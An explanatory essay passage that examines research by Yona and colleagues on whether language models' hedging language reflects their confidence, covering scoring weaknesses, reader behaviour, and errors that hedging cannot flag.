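The model's confidence must also be a useful guide to whether its answer is right. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that post-training tends to make models overconfident. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten when asked a question repeatedly, but such answers are right only 70% of the time. Wording that accurately reflects its 90% confidence will still mislead the reader.

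### Do hedges help readers?

Hedging every answer would give readers no information, but the score that Yona and colleagues use doesn't fully penalize it. They say that wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5, which is true if the model always sounds certain. By their formula, a model whose wording always suggests a 50% chance would differ from its actual confidence by only 0.25 on average, and would score 0.75.

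That is higher than current leading models score, even though the hedges would not help distinguish one answer from another. A better test would also check whether the wording becomes more confident as the model's internal confidence rises. AUROC could measure this, with the wording as the confidence signal.

Companies may also worry that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues argue that a hedge doesn't have to interrupt the user much. In a long report, a model could mark one doubtful date and state the rest plainly. This would be more useful than a general warning at the bottom of every reply because it shows the user which date to check.

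Evidence on whether readers act on hedges is the weakest part of the case. Yona and colleagues cite earlier research on how expressions of doubt affect users' trust, but run no experiment with readers. The decisiveness score doesn't show how people respond either, because researchers use a language model to estimate how a reader would interpret the wording. People may interpret "probably" differently from the model, or copy the date without the hedge.

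In the earlier example with 100 answers, whether hedging works better than abstaining depends on whether users check the hedged answers. If the model abstains on its 50 doubtful answers, users get 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If it hedges instead and users check every hedged answer, they can also confirm 15 more right answers. If they ignore the hedges, they accept all 40 errors, and abstention would have served them better. Some people seem not to check even when they have a strong reason to, like the lawyers who filed more fake cases after a court had already caught them doing so.

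Hedging also can't mark errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose the treaty was signed in 1846 but the model says 1848 in all ten attempts. If its wording matches its confidence, it will state 1848 as a fact, and a reader can't tell the error from a right answer. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would state some wrong answers with confidence. If it gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and a hedge mild enough to fit 95% confidence is unlikely to make anyone check them.

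Access to a search tool may not prevent these errors either. A model that used its confidence to decide when to search, as Yona and colleagues suggest, would never look up the treaty it confidently dates to 1848.
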